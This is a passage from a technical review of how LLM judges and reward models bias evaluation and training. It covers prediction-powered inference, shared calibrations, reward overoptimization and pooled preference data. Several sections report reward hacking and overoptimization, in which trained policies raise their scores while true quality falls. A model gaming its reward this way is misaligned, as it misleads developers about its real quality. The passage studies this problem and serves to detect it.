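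Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples with the same labels, prediction-powered inference is at least as precise as the error-rate correction. For yes-or-no judgments, PPI++ with the best λ reaches the highest possible precision without further assumptions. With finer scores, such as ratings from 1 to 5, it can be better to first learn the expected label at each score, as Causal Judge Evaluation does, and then add the mean residual.

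They also estimated Claude Opus 4's win rate against three rivals in Chatbot Arena, using 10% of the votes as labels (41 to 49 per rival) and two GPT models as judges. The 90% intervals had these average widths:

| Method | Average width of the interval |
|---|---|
| PPI++ and equivalents | 0.27 to 0.30 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.35 to 0.44 |
| Error-rate correction | 0.76 to 0.96 |

An interval at least 0.76 wide is nearly useless, since a win rate can only lie between 0 and 1. Even the best methods gained nothing from the judges here, because the standard formula gives an interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide from the 41 to 49 votes alone.

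The judges in this experiment had a J between 0.14 and 0.46, which was too weak to help. If half of the outputs are good and the judge is equally accurate on good and bad ones, Chen and colleagues' variance formula implies that unlimited verdicts reduce the number of labels needed by a fraction J². A judge with a J of 0.3 cuts the number by 9%, and one with a J of 0.7 cuts it by 49%.

The judges' error rates also differed between rivals. GPT-4o mini's J was 0.43 when Claude's opponent was Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.14 when it was Qwen3-235B. With so few votes, each figure could be off by about 0.25, so the difference may be chance. If it is real, applying error rates measured with one rival to another would be a problem.

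### One calibration for two models

Sharing one set of labels between policies is cheaper than labelling outputs from each. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examined what this does to comparisons. If both models get the same error rates, the specificity cancels in the subtraction, leaving

estimated gap = gap in share accepted / J

J is positive for any judge that beats guessing, so a shared correction can make a raw lead larger but can never reverse it. If the judge's bias has put the worse model ahead, the correction increases that model's estimated lead.

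If the judge's true error rates for a model differ from the borrowed ones, the bias in that model's estimate is

(share good × difference in sensitivity − share bad × difference in specificity) / J

where each difference is the model's own rate minus the borrowed one, and J comes from the borrowed rates.

Fiedler tested this on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions, with answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The judges read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether it led to the correct option. A third of the questions provided labels. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

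| Subject | True lead | Raw verdicts | Qwen's error rates for both | Separate error rates | PPI++ with each model's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.7 |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.2 |
| Law | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | −13.0 | +1.1 |
| Engineering | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | −7.3 | +4.7 |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the judge accepted only 75% of its correct answers, compared with 99% of Qwen's. The raw verdicts therefore put Qwen 12.7 points ahead. Dividing by Qwen's J of 0.38 increased that lead to 33 points (95% interval 19 to 49). With a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, the shared correction put Qwen 21.8 points ahead, and both corrected results look conclusive even though they favor the worse model.

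Estimating error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the results were still uncertain. The biology interval ran from Qwen leading by 64 points to Gemma leading by 53, because J for Gemma's answers was only 0.09. PPI++ correctly identified the better model in three of the four subjects. In the fourth, where the models were practically tied, its estimated difference was close to zero.

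PPI++ wasn't reliable in biology either. It estimated Gemma's lead at about three times its true size, and three of its four intervals (two judges, two label counts) excluded the true value. All four intervals came from the same random split of the questions. With a judge this weak, PPI++ relies mostly on the labelled questions, so Gemma probably did unusually well on those by chance.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them as a warning sign. In biology the difference was 0.29, clearly more than chance, so a developer who checked it would have had reason not to share the calibration. In mathematics and engineering, the intervals for the difference included zero, but the shared correction still produced significant leads that were false or far too large.

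Comparing J alone can miss the problem, because a judge can have the same J for two models but different error rates. Suppose the judge has 80% sensitivity and 70% specificity for one model, and 70% and 80% for the other. J is 0.5 for both, but using the second model's rates to correct the first model's score would overstate its accuracy by 20 percentage points. The engineering results partly fit this pattern. The judge rejected 64% of Gemma's wrong answers and 80% of Qwen's, but its sensitivity was slightly higher for Gemma. Developers should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately, and collect more labels if a difference is inconclusive.

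Fiedler chose the two models because they perform similarly on these subjects, which makes their ranking easy to get wrong. The evidence also covers only one pair of models and four subjects, so it shows that sharing error rates can fail badly, but not how often. If the same judge had compared two versions of one model, its error rates might have been much closer.

### How many labels a check needs

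Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per policy for the residual test. How small an error this can detect depends on how much the residuals vary. If their standard deviation is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the mean residual has a 95% margin of about ±0.055 with 50 labels and ±0.028 with 200. For an 80% chance of detecting an error of a given size, a developer needs about

labels = (2.8 × standard deviation / error)²

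which is 125 labels for an error of 0.05 and 784 for an error of 0.02. Right-or-wrong labels usually vary more. With a standard deviation of 0.4, detecting an error of 0.05 takes about 500 labels. The calibration in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* had an error of about that size when it carried over to Qwen3-1.7B, so a check with 200 right-or-wrong labels could easily have missed it.

Passing the check with few labels is weak evidence of transport. Reporting the mean residual with its interval is more informative than reporting only a pass, because readers can compare the interval with the gap between the policies. If one policy leads another by 0.03 and the mean residuals are known only to within 0.055, the check doesn't show which policy is better.

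Ranking two policies takes more labels than checking one, because it depends on the difference between two uncertain mean residuals. If the two estimates are independent, each policy needs twice as many labels for the same precision. Labelling both policies' outputs to the same prompts can reduce this number, since the judge may make similar mistakes on both.

The cost can still be modest when labels are cheap. In the Chatbot Arena experiment, GPT-5 labels for all five policies would have cost $55, while scoring everything with the judge and labelling 250 of the base policy's outputs cost $4.05, excluding the residual tests. At the same price per label, testing the other four policies would add $0.44 with 50 labels each. With 784 labels each, it would add about $6.90, bringing the total to about $11, a fifth of the cost of labelling everything. Labels from human experts would cost much more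 relative to scores, so the number of labels would determine almost the whole budget.

Fitting the calibration also takes labels. With 1,000 prompts and 50 labels, about 90% of the variance in an estimate came from uncertainty about the calibration function f. Landesberg and Narayan calculate that, for the same budget, labelling about 17% of the outputs would have given the most precise estimates. If the number of labels is fixed, spreading them over a larger set of prompts works better than labelling a large share of a small set.

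Lee and colleagues give an example of the error-rate correction in which about 200 labels bring the width of the 95% interval below 0.1. But the estimated share of good outputs in that example is zero, and the interval can't extend below zero. If half of the outputs are good and the judge has the same 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, reaching that width takes about 640 labels according to their variance formula, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. Labelling a random sample of the policy's outputs and ignoring the judge would take only about 380.

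Lee and colleagues work out when the correction works better than using the labels directly. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%, and the share of good outputs must not be too far from half. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini was already accurate enough on the easier AlpacaEval comparisons.

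The correction would need far fewer labels if one set of error rates could serve many policies. For ten policies, 640 shared labels would replace about 3,800 direct ones. But the error rates must be the same for every policy, and a developer can check that only by labelling some of each policy's outputs. Sharing may be worth the risk for a family of similar policies that someone has already checked. It is safer to label a new developer's policy separately, and PPI++ can use those labels without assuming anything about the other policies.

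## Training a policy against a fixed reward model

A check against trusted labels covers only one policy, but training creates a new policy with every update. Developers usually train the reward model once and keep it fixed through hundreds of policy updates. Each update makes high-scoring outputs more likely, so the policy moves towards whatever the reward model overrates as well as towards quality. A developer who reads a rising average score as progress is claiming that the later policy is better than the earlier one. The claim is right only if the average score has risen by more than the reward model's bias has.

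### Scores that rise while quality falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model in place of human raters, because collecting human ratings at every step would have been too expensive. They trained smaller proxy reward models to imitate the gold model, then trained policies against the proxies. As a policy trained, its proxy score kept rising, while its gold score peaked and then fell. Researchers call this overoptimization.

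The distance a policy has moved is its KL divergence from the starting policy:

KL = average of log(P(y | x) / P_start(y | x)) over the policy's own outputs

If d is the square root of KL, the gain in gold score under reinforcement learning follows

gain = d × (α − β × log d)

where α and β depend on the reward model's size and training data. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, for example, the gain peaks at 1.8 when KL is about 20 and is back to zero when KL is about 148. Beyond that point the policy is worse than it was before training, even if its proxy score is at a record high.

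Many developers subtract a KL penalty from the score. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this raised the proxy score a policy reached at a given KL but didn't measurably raise the gold score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods such as DPO, which use no separate reward model. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline with these methods either.

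More preference data helps, but slowly. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), performance grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is how far the policy may move in KL. Once K is large enough, only M matters, and increasing M from 10,000 to 100,000 raises the ceiling by about 12%.

Ordinary noise can't explain why the gold score falls. In the earlier example of an unbiased scorer with normally distributed noise, each extra point of score still predicted half a point of quality, so picking outputs with higher scores would raise average quality, though by less than the score. For quality to fall, training must find outputs that score well for reasons that have little to do with quality, and these must have been rare among the starting policy's outputs.

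This doesn't happen in every run. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, the calibration held throughout training, and the policy's answers grew longer without scoring higher.

### Why a reward model's fit goes out of date

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) attributes overoptimization to how developers fit reward models. No reward model can represent people's preferences exactly, so training finds the best approximation for the outputs in its data, and a different approximation may be best for another policy's outputs.

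Suppose answers improve up to 300 words and get worse after that, but the reward model can only add or subtract a fixed amount per word. If the starting policy mostly writes 100 to 300 words, the best fit rewards length. Training then pushes the policy to 400 or 500 words, where the best fit would penalize length, but the fixed reward model still rewards it. Even unlimited data from the starting policy wouldn't help, because the fit would only approach the per-word amount that works best for that policy's answers. Statisticians call such an estimate inconsistent. The training algorithm computes policy updates from the scores, so the updates are generally wrong too.

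The direct remedy is to have people label new outputs after each update. Ackermann and colleagues avoid this by reusing the old labels with different weights. If π₁ is the starting policy and π the current one, each pair of outputs gets the weight

w = π(y⁺ | x) × π(y⁻ | x) / (π₁(y⁺ | x) × π₁(y⁻ | x))

A pair counts 25 times as much as before if both its outputs have become five times more likely, and 1/25 as much if both have become five times less likely. The labels remain valid because people's choice between two texts doesn't depend on which policy wrote them. In the example, the few long answers in the original data would get large weights, and the refitted reward model would start to penalize length.

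With enough data, the weighted fit approaches the best fit for the current policy. But the bound on its error grows in proportion to the largest weight, and weighting can't add outputs that are missing from the data. In the toy example, no weighting of policy A's outputs could reveal the reward model's bias.

Refitting after every update would be too slow, so Ackermann and colleagues refit after every 100,000 training samples. They also changed the KL penalty to measure distance from the policy at the last refit instead of from the starting policy. The table shows how often a Skywork reward model, which also labelled the training data, scored the trained policy's output higher than a reference answer.

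| Task and policy | Fixed reward model | One refit | Two refits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

Two refits added 9 to 28 points for summaries and about 3 for chat. Only the first row averages several runs. The refits take little extra compute, increasing the training time of the Pythia 1B policy from 549 to 653 minutes.

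### How much the weights contribute

The weights may contribute little to these gains. The probability of a long text is a product of many token probabilities, so the raw weights vary enormously. To reduce this variation, Ackermann and colleagues raised each weight to the power of 0.001. A pair that has become a million times more likely then gets a weight of 1.014, so nearly all pairs count about equally when the reward model is refitted.

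In a separate run with Pythia 1B, a policy trained on summaries with a fixed reward model won 59.6% of comparisons, and the full method with two refits won 71.7%. Changing only the KL penalty, with no refit, raised the win rate to 67.5%, about two thirds of the full method's improvement. Stronger weights didn't consistently help. With one refit, the win rate was 74.3% at exponents of 0.001 and 0.01, but 70.0% at 0.003.

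The experiments did not include a comparison with a reward model refitted on equally weighted data. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models trained on the same data with different seeds make partly different errors, so replacing the reward model midway might help just because the policy has learned to exploit the old one's errors. A small simulation that used the full weights supports the theory more clearly. Its outputs were points on a plane, and its reward model was a tiny neural network. The reward model's accuracy on the current policy's outputs fell during training, and refitting restored it.

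The method also requires the starting policy's probability for every output in the preference data. This rules out data from commercial models whose output probabilities aren't available, and data with no recorded source.

Other methods refit the reward model on the policy's recent outputs. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) trains a reward model to distinguish human demonstrations from a policy's outputs. When the reward model was frozen, the average output grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens during training, and regular refits suppressed this growth. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) alternates updates to the policy and the reward model, using new preferences from a simulator. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) instead feeds the policy's internal activations into the reward model, so the same text can get a different score as the policy changes.

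Refitting the reward model may improve training, but average scores from before and after a refit aren't comparable because they come from different reward models. Developers who refit need a separate, fixed measure to track progress.

### Reward models that select well and train badly

If overoptimization depended only on a reward model's accuracy, the reward models that do best on benchmarks should also train the best policies. *RewardBench 2* tested how well benchmark scores predict a reward model's performance in selection and in training. For selection, 113 reward models each picked the output they rated best out of 16 from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an early version of Tulu, on tasks such as mathematics and coding. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of their picks.

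For training, they started each run from the same Tulu model and used 17 reward models with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before training. The last column shows its average at the best point in each run.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine based on Tulu, with Tulu's preference data | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
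| Three deliberately bad ones based on Tulu | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Two based on Tulu, with only Skywork's data | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Three based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

The Llama-based reward models were the best of the 17 on the benchmark and at selection, but they improved the policy by at most 2.3 points. The nine in the first row improved it by 5.4 to 6.6 points, and the one with the lowest benchmark score did as well as the rest. The two lineages are closely related, since both start from the same pretrained Llama model.

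One possible explanation is that the scores mean something different for Tulu's outputs. This could harm training if the reward model were biased towards some of those outputs over others, for example by pulling the policy towards Llama's style. Reward models lean slightly towards outputs from their own lineage, so a Llama-based one may score all of Tulu's outputs too low. That wouldn't harm training, because PPO compares each score with the score it expects for the prompt, which cancels any constant offset.

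The Llama-based reward models also picked the best outputs from the starting policy, so they seem to order its outputs well, at least on the test prompts. Unfamiliar training prompts can't explain all of their failure, because one of the three learned from the same Tulu data that worked well for the Tulu-based reward models. The problem could have arisen later in training, after the policy's outputs had changed. Trusted labels on outputs from several points in each run would show whether the scores had become misleading.

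Alternatively, the policies may have barely changed during training. This could happen if the reward models gave Tulu's outputs such similar scores that the KL penalty outweighed the differences. The gap remained when the researchers reduced the penalty by about a third, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested whether a reward model's accuracy on the policy's own outputs predicts the results of optimization better than its accuracy on ordinary benchmark outputs. They trained ten reward models from one Llama 3 model, reversing a different share of the labels for each, and used each in turn as the gold standard for the other nine. Accuracy on benchmark outputs had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-N and 0.61 with those of PPO. For accuracy on outputs from the policy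 they went on to train, the correlations were 0.64 with best-of-N and 0.65 with PPO.

If unfamiliar outputs were the main reason that accuracy poorly predicts training results, testing on the policy's own outputs should have helped more. But all ten reward models shared the policy's base model, and the outputs came from before training, so we can't infer from this result what would happen with other lineages or later outputs. Wen and colleagues also found that accuracy predicted PPO results less well as they rewrote more of the test prompts. This fits the weaker results of the two reward models trained only on Skywork's data.

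### Accurate scores that are too close together

A reward model can also train a policy slowly even if it ranks every pair of outputs correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training speed depends on reward variance, the variance in the scores of a policy's outputs to one prompt.

Suppose a policy has three equally likely outputs, with quality 1, 2 and 3. One reward model scores them 0, 0.01 and 0.02, in the right order. Another scores them 0, 2 and 1, and so puts the best two in the wrong order. In a simple model of training, each output's log-odds change at the rate

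probability × (score − average score)

Early in training, the first reward model barely changes the policy. The second quickly makes the worst output rarer, and average quality initially rises 50 times as fast as with the first. If training continues for long enough, the policy trained with the second model settles on the output of quality 2, while the one trained with the first reaches quality 3. Developers usually stop after a few passes through the prompts, when the policy trained with the less accurate reward model may still have the higher average quality.

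Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to

variance^(−1/3)

so dividing the variance by 1,000 makes this minimum ten times longer. Since the variance depends on which outputs a policy tends to write, the best reward model depends on the policy. A reward model that distinguishes good programs from excellent ones but gives all broken programs the same score could train a strong programmer well. It would teach nothing to a policy that writes only broken programs.

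The main experiment used a reward model called ArmoRM as the true reward. Five other reward models were trained on ArmoRM's labels. They differed in the share of prompts for which the training outputs came from the policy, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. For the remaining prompts, the outputs came from a public dataset. The experiment also included a modified ArmoRM that ranks outputs in the same order but puts their scores closer together. All rewards were on a common scale.

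| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on the dataset's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of data from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. Even the unsqueezed true reward improved it more slowly at first than one of the imperfect reward models did. After one pass through the prompts, the increase in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs. The negative correlation depends on the choice of rewards, which included two perfectly accurate ones with low variance. A simple average of variance and accuracy had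 the strongest correlation, at 0.94.

The true reward means the same thing for every policy by definition, yet training on it didn't improve the policy fastest. Poor training results, such as those of the Llama-based reward models in *RewardBench 2*, therefore don't prove that the scores' meaning changed. *RewardBench 2* doesn't report reward variance for its 17 runs, so we can't tell how much of the gap in results is due to variance.

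The table also contains evidence that accuracy on the dataset's pairs doesn't carry over well to the policy's. The reward model trained without the policy's outputs was right on 76.2% of the dataset's pairs but only 58.7% of the policy's. Difficulty may explain part of this gap, since two outputs from one policy may be closer in quality and so harder to rank. It isn't the whole explanation, because the reward model trained only on the policy's outputs did slightly better on those pairs than on the dataset's. Razin and colleagues report that reward models with low accuracy on the policy's own outputs tended to cause reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores without the quality they should reflect.

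High variance alone isn't enough to make a reward model useful. In a second experiment, with four public reward models and several Pythia and Llama policies, the most useful reward model differed between policies. One small Gemma-based model had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own scores, but quality didn't rise as much because the model was too inaccurate.

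### Errors that do no harm, and errors that help

A reward model's accuracy may be a poor guide to training because it counts every error equally. The 2026 sequel, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyses which errors affect a policy.

An error in an output's score usually does no harm if the score is below the policy's current average, because training makes such outputs rarer whether they score slightly too low or far too low. An error on an output that the policy almost never writes also has little effect, because training changes each output in proportion to its probability. However, the proof covers a limited training time, and the longer the training, the rarer the output must be at the start. If a reward model overrates an unusual style, the error may therefore be harmless in a short training run but harmful in a long one.

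Some reward model errors even help training. In a simulation, the best output had a true reward of 1, a mediocre one had 0.8 and the others had −1. When the mediocre output was initially much more likely than the best one, a policy trained on the true reward got stuck on the mediocre output. A reward that wrongly gave the mediocre output −1 led the policy straight to the best one. By the same mechanism, some errors do harm without any reward hacking, because the policy can get stuck on a bad output with a mediocre score even if the best output has the highest score.

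Partial credit can have this effect in practice. The researchers trained a small Qwen model to follow two instructions at once, one of which might be to start the response with a verb. When the policy already followed one instruction much more often than the other, giving half a point for each sometimes taught it only the easier one. Rewarding only outputs that followed both could teach both, although partial credit worked better in other cases.

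The researchers also designed a version of accuracy that ignores a wrong ranking if all the worse outputs score below the policy's average. Across 13 reward models and four policies, it usually predicted the improvement from training better than ordinary accuracy did. But its correlation with that improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so developers still lack a reliable way to choose a reward model without first training a policy with it.

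### A judge that tests better and trains worse

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (October 2026), Raychev, Lile and Rafailov found the same mismatch in judges. They trained Qwen3 models to choose the better of two stories. "Thinking" judges wrote out their reasoning before the verdict, while "Answer-Only" judges gave just the verdict. The gold standard was a larger Answer-Only judge with 32 billion parameters, which had learned from Reddit votes and agreed with them on 79% of new pairs.

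Thinking judges agreed with the gold judge more often than Answer-Only judges did at every size. The researchers then used both types to train policies with online DPO, in which the policy writes new pairs of stories and learns from the judge's choices. In seven of eight settings, the policy trained by the Answer-Only judge reached a higher peak according to the gold judge. The average advantage was 126 Elo points, which normally means winning about 67% of comparisons. After their peak, policies trained by Thinking judges lost 130 points on average, compared with 60 for those trained by Answer-Only judges.

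Further training could make a judge more accurate but less useful for training a policy. One Thinking judge's agreement with the gold judge rose from 79.2% of pairs partway through its training to 82.3% at the end, but the policy trained against the earlier version was better.

Raychev and colleagues caution that the gold judge's preferences may shift as the stories change. It was trained on stories by people, and nobody checked its scores for the policies' later stories against human judgment. The gold judge and the Answer-Only judges also share a format and a model family. If their preferences shift in the same way on unfamiliar stories, the gold judge would favour the policies trained with the Answer-Only judges. The two types of judge were also trained by different methods, so the comparison can't separate the effect of judge type from the effect of training method.

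A different Qwen model, used as a second judge, picked the Answer-Only policies' stories in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is inconclusive. The high ratings also did not reflect some repetition in the stories. In one setting, 94% of the Answer-Only policy's stories at its peak began with the same line.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found the opposite. Policies trained by small judges that didn't reason earned rising scores from those judges while their gold ratings collapsed. Policies trained by reasoning judges peaked at higher gold ratings and declined less. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI reasoning model, so in both studies the better training judges were the same type as the gold judge. This could be a coincidence, since the studies also differ in other ways, but we would expect it if the gold judges shared some biases with judges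 of their own type.

Raychev and colleagues suggest comparing their gold judge with the Qwen model it came from, on human stories and on stories from early and late in training. If the two agree more on late stories than on early ones, that would suggest the gold judge was reverting to the Qwen model's preferences. People would still need to compare the stories to find out which policy writes better ones.

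## Selecting and learning from outputs pooled from several models

Developers often pool outputs from several policies and use a reward model's scores to choose among them. They may show the user the top-scoring answer, keep the high-scoring outputs as training data, or pair the highest-scoring output with the lowest to train another model on the preference. Because this compares scores across policies, a bias that is harmless in best-of-N sampling from a single policy can determine which output is chosen.

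### One threshold for two policies

Suppose a developer wants outputs of quality 2 or better and uses the toy reward model, which gives half its weight to style. Policy A's outputs of quality 1, 2 and 3 score 1, 2 and 3. Policy B's outputs of quality 0, 1 and 2 also score 1, 2 and 3. A threshold of 3 admits B's output of quality 2 but rejects A's output of quality 2. Lowering the threshold to 2 admits A's output, but also B's output of quality 1.

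Adding B to the pool can be worse than ignoring it. If the developer draws one output from each policy, keeps the one with the higher score and settles ties by coin toss, the kept output has an average quality of 1.94. A single random output from A averages 2, and the better of two outputs from A averages 2.44.

Drawing more outputs can make the problem worse. When the style value of each of B's outputs equals its quality plus 3, B's outputs score 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. B then supplies the winner 67% of the time with one draw from each policy, 84% with four draws from each, and over 99% with sixteen. With sixteen draws from each, the winner almost always has quality 2, although A can produce outputs of quality 3.

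Stricter thresholds have a similar effect. Suppose two policies are equally good and their scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, but the scorer adds 0.5 to one policy's scores. If each policy supplies half of the pool, the favoured one accounts for 66% of the outputs that score at least 1 point above the other policy's mean, 75% of those at least 2 points above and 82% of those at least 3 points above. Raising the threshold to get better data therefore also makes the dataset more one-sided.

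Voting can reduce the random errors in selection. In *Majority of the Bests*, Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025) studied problems with a definite answer, where an imperfect reward model often makes best-of-N pick a wrong one. They resampled the scored outputs many times, recorded the answer with the highest score each time, and chose the most frequent one. This beat ordinary best-of-N in 25 of 30 combinations of benchmark, language model and reward model. Each combination used outputs from only one language model. In a mixed pool, outputs from a policy that the reward model consistently overrates would tend to score highest in most of the resamples too, so voting wouldn't remove the bias.

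### Routing prompts

Before any output is generated, a router estimates each policy's expected score on the prompt and sends the prompt to the policy with the highest estimate. Suppose policies A and B are equally good overall, but A's lead in quality varies between prompts, following a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Perfect routing then improves average quality by 0.40 points over using either policy alone. If the scorer adds 0.5 to B's scores, the router wrongly sends B the 19% of prompts on which A leads by less than 0.5, and the improvement falls to 0.35. With a bias of 1, it falls to 0.24.

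A moderate bias does little harm here because the misrouted prompts are those where the policies' outputs are close in quality. It does much more harm when one policy is better on every prompt. In the toy example, A's output is always better by one point, so routing can't improve on always using A, and a bias of more than one point against A sends every prompt to the worse policy.

### Preference pairs from one model or several

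Many preference datasets mix outputs from different models. UltraFeedback, a widely used one, takes outputs from four of 17 models for each prompt. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how the source of the outputs affects safety. They trained six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters using DPO, which makes the preferred output in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. The datasets all used the same 10,000 safety-related prompts but took their pairs from different sources.

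The researchers then gave each trained model, or learner, 100 harmful requests, and GPT-4o rated the responses from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. Only a response rated 5 counted as a successful attack. The averages below are over the six learners.

| Preferred output | Rejected output | Average attack success | Range across learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by people in the original dataset | Learner's own | 57% | 31% to 69% |
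| From a larger open model | Learner's own | 55% | 33% to 69% |
| From GPT-4o | Learner's own | 54% | 30% to 66% |
| Highest score among six models | Lowest score among six models | 28% | 3% to 45% |
| Original pairs with human labels | Original pairs with human labels | 26% | 4% to 41% |
| Highest score among eleven models | Lowest score among eleven models | 22% | 4% to 39% |
| Highest score among learner's own | Lowest score among learner's own | 14% | 1% to 29% |

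Learners trained only on their own outputs were the safest in all six cases. The fairest comparison is with the pools of six and eleven models, because a reward model chose the pairs there too. For three of the learners, the advantage over the eleven-model pool was 3 points or less, which is too small to be convincing with 100 requests. Learners trained on the larger pool were also slightly safer on average than those trained on the smaller one, so safety didn't fall steadily as models were added.

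The effect seems specific to safety. In a parallel experiment with general prompts, each learner's average score on five standard benchmarks differed by at most 2 percentage points between data sources.

### Did the learners pick up style?

Wang and colleagues think learners trained on mixed pairs relied on superficial cues. When GPT-4o wrote every preferred output and the learner every rejected one, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps. A linear classifier could also separate the preferred outputs from the rejected ones almost perfectly. The learner could therefore have satisfied the training objective by recognising GPT-4o's writing, without learning what makes a response safe.

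But they couldn't identify the cue. In one set of mixed pairs, the attack success rate was 51%. It was 49% after they matched the average lengths of preferred and rejected outputs, 60% after they removed formatting artefacts, and 53% when they kept only pairs whose outputs were equally relevant to the prompt.

Wrong labels may explain part of the result. In the first three rows of the table, the learner's own output is always the rejected one, even if it was a good refusal, so training could make the learner less likely to refuse. A reward model could have corrected some of these labels. Wang and colleagues describe a version of the GPT-4o dataset labelled by a reward model, but their table of safety results doesn't include it. The gap between 14% and more than 50% therefore reflects changes in both the outputs and the labelling.

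Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) provide clearer evidence in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that DPO can teach pure style. They trained a small Llama model on pairs in which the preferred answer had three bold section headings and the rejected one had two. The number of sections the model wrote per answer rose from 5.9 before training to 81.1 afterwards. When they trained it with the labels reversed, it wrote 1.1, and when both answers in each pair had three sections, it wrote 6.1. The model exaggerated the difference within the pairs instead of copying the preferred answers.

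This makes pooled pairs risky even when every label is correct. With the version of B whose style is quality plus 3, the highest-scoring output in the pool is B's best and the lowest is A's worst. B's output is better by 1 point of quality, but it also has 4 more points of style. A's own highest- and lowest-scoring outputs differ by 2 points in both. Pairs from the pool would therefore teach the learner more about style and less about quality than pairs from A alone.

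A model can still learn quality from labels based only on which model wrote each answer. Geng and colleagues also trained an early version of Tulu on pairs of answers from two small Qwen models, always labeling the 3-billion-parameter model's answer as better than the 1.5-billion-parameter model's. The learner's average on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Tulu's standard preference data, which combine outputs from many stronger models with labels from GPT-4o, raised it to 63.0. Both datasets increased accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 31.2% to 42.6%, so the learner hadn't just adopted a style that judges like.

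GPT-4o agreed with the size-based labels on 80.5% of the Qwen pairs, so which model wrote an output was a good guide to its quality. The two Qwen models probably also differ less in style than GPT-4o and a 7-billion-parameter learner do. The learner's own outputs were not in the pairs. So source labels seem to work best when the models differ much more in quality than in style.

### When other models' outputs help

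Preference pairs are on-policy if the learner wrote the outputs, and off-policy if other models did. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the two. PairRM, a model that compares two outputs, labelled all the pairs. The table shows the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, after each round of DPO. The win rate was 8.1% before the first round, and the second round started from the model trained on the off-policy pool.

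| Source of the pairs | After first round | After second round |
|---|---|---|
| Pool of many models | 20.8% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3 only | 13.5% | 29.3% |
| Zephyr's own outputs | 13.7% | 33.3% |

In the first round, the pool worked best, although its outputs were worse on average than Llama 3's. Sun and colleagues conclude that a weak learner benefits most from variety and a stronger one from quality. The results for Llama 3 as a learner fit this explanation, since it rose from 24.6% to 34.0% with its own outputs and to 27.7% with the pool.

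Style may have contributed to Zephyr's early gain. The average length of its answers more than doubled after training on the pool, but rose by only about half after training on its own outputs. The win rate is adjusted for length, but not for other features that the AlpacaEval judge may favor.

*SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) found that the better source also depends on the task. On AlpacaEval, a Llama model did better on mathematics and coding prompts when trained on its own outputs (by 5.7 and 7.0 points), and better on creative writing and recommendations when trained on UltraFeedback's outputs (by 2.9 and 3.3 points). The same reward model labelled the pairs from both sources.

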